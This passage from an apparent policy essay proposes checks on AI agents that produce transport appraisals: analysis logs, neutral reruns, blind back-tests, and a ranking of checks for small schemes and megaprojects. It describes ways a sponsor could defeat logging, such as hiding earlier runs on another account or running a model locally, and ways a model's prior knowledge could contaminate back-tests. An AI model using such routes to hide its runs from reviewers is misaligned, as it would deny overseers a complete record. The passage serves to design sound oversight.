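The council could have reached its 1.9 in several ways. On the invented figures, the best of 30 neutral runs averages 1.90, and the best of three hopeful runs averages almost the same. A single lucky run could also give 1.9, and the submitted document would look the same in each case. The analysis log shows which of these happened, provided that the council hands over every run.

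Miao and colleagues used their records to separate the effect of exploring from the effect of picking a result to report, and the same calculation works for the tram appraisal. If the agent's first drafts average a benefit-cost ratio of 1.45, its last drafts average 1.60 and the council submits 1.9, then exploring added 0.15 and picking added 0.30. The reviewer can then go straight to the point where someone picked the result, without reading the whole record.

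The records would also show which choices affect the result most. On the immigration question, a machine-learning model could usually predict from an analysis's recorded choices whether its estimated effect was positive or negative. With a few hundred logged tram appraisals, a ministry could probably learn which two or three assumptions to look at first.

Logs are cheap to store and software can count the runs, but it is hard to know whether a log is complete. A council can search for a favourable result on one account and then produce a log on another that omits the earlier runs. It can also run a free model on its own computers, where no outside company keeps a record. Ministries could reduce the problem by supplying the accounts that sponsors must use and by requiring the company that runs the model to certify the number of runs.

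Wei and colleagues adopted a rule worth copying. Their software counts the analyses the agent declared, those in its history and those it actually ran, then corrects for the largest of the three counts. If the history is missing, the software withholds the claim. It is unclear how much the rule adds in practice, because removing it changed none of the results in their main test, where the other rules had already caught the same claims.

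Compulsory logs might discourage analysts from testing their assumptions if officials treat a long log as suspicious. A careful analyst who tries forty versions to understand a scheme will have a longer log than a careless one who tries a single version. The ministry should say in advance that it doesn't mind how many runs there are, as long as it can see them all.

### Back-tests on finished projects

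The tram's appraisal could pass every check so far even if the tram went on to attract only half the forecast passengers. Testing accuracy requires comparing forecasts with what happened on real projects. In a back-test, the ministry gives the agent the documents available when the government decided to build an earlier line, asks for a forecast, and compares it with the line's actual results.

The Department for Transport's evaluation shows why the agent has to work blind. In one part, human researchers analysed 9,100 answers to 11 questions without seeing the tool's work, and the tool by itself found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. In live consultations, officials started from the tool's list of themes and corrected it. The tool had found 90% of the themes on the corrected lists.

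The scores for sorting answers into themes showed a similar gap, with the tool scoring 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in the live one on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. Some of the improvement may be real, since the two tests used different consultations and the developers upgraded the tool between pilots. But the evaluators acknowledge that anchoring on the tool's answers may have affected the live results.

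The evaluators also measured how often people agreed with one another, which is a fairer benchmark for the tool than perfect agreement. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.52 with each other and the tool scored 0.56 with people. However, crowd workers had done most of that human analysis. On one question that two of the department's own researchers analysed, the researchers scored 0.77 with each other and the tool only 0.60 with them. A tool can therefore match a human baseline because the baseline is weak. The same problem would arise in a back-test of rail forecasts, where the original planners would be easy to beat, so the agent should also have to beat a reference class forecast.

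Appraisals are easier to test than analyses of consultation responses, where experts may never agree on what the themes are. An appraisal's forecasts can eventually be compared with outcomes, such as the number of passengers on a tram.

The main difficulty is that the model may already know the results. If it has read about a line's disappointing first year, it will "forecast" that year very well, even if told to forget it. The ministry could use lines that opened after the model's training data ended, or small schemes with unpublished results. It could also ask the model about each line without giving it any documents, and drop every line that it seems to know. The agent must have no web access during the test, or it will look up the answer.

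These rules leave few railways to test on. Suppose the ministry wants to tell an unbiased agent from one whose forecasts are followed by passenger numbers 25% lower than predicted, on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 28%, as in Flyvbjerg's 2005 rail sample without Karlsruhe, it needs about 10 lines for a good chance of detecting the difference. With Karlsruhe included, the standard deviation is 52% and it needs about 34. British data on rail passengers cover only 14 projects of any age, so a rail back-test would need foreign lines. Roads and junctions open far more often, and a test on those is feasible now.

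Most of the cost is staff time, because someone has to find the old documents and remove every trace of the result. Officials in the consultation pilots took one to five hours to check themes against 100 short answers, and an appraisal file is much longer. The work also needs repeating. The department's developers had to rewrite their prompts and evaluate the tool again whenever they changed models.

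A back-test also becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting an agent until it does well on the same 30 projects, because its score becomes a poor guide to how it will perform on others. The evaluators of the consultation tool admit to some risk of this. Companies that sell appraisal agents would have a strong reason to train on any public test, so the ministry should keep some of the test projects secret.

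### Which checks to run first

A ministry is unlikely to introduce all six tests at once, so the table ranks them for a £5m junction and for a megaproject costing several billion pounds. Because there are no trials of these tests on appraisals, the ranking is based on cost, which failure would do the most damage, and whether the test is practical for a project of that size.

| Check | Small scheme | Megaproject |
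|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 1 | 5 |
| Back-test | 2 | 4 |
| Neutral reruns | 3 | 1 |
| Analysis log | 4 | 2 |
| Swap test | 5 | 6 |
| Plan fixed in advance | 6 | 3 |

Nobody will spend long on the junction, so the best checks are ones the ministry can set up once and apply to every appraisal. Fixed code catches wrong discount rates and missing sensitivity tests without human effort. One back-test of the agent on small road schemes would cover hundreds of later appraisals, and such schemes suit back-testing because few models will have been trained on text about a junction in a market town. A dozen reruns with neutral instructions are affordable and would reveal a benefit-cost ratio that is far from typical. The council should still lodge its log, since that is free, but officials will rarely have time to read it.

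A megaproject's sponsor has far more reason to search for a good benefit-cost ratio. Checking for this with several hundred neutral reruns and a full reading of the log would cost less than a few weeks of consultants' time. Fixing the analysis plan in advance also matters more for a megaproject. In Melbourne, the argument over whether to discount the Suburban Rail Loop at 4% or 7% came after the business case. If the state and its agencies had settled the rate beforehand, neither side would have known which one suited it.

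Back-tests rank lower for megaprojects because few are comparable and all the famous ones will be in the models' training data. Fixed code also helps less, since most of the uncertainty is in a large transport model built for that one project. The swap test ranks last because an agent that recognises the project already has information from years of newspaper coverage that the government wants it, and deleting a hopeful sentence from the brief won't remove that information.
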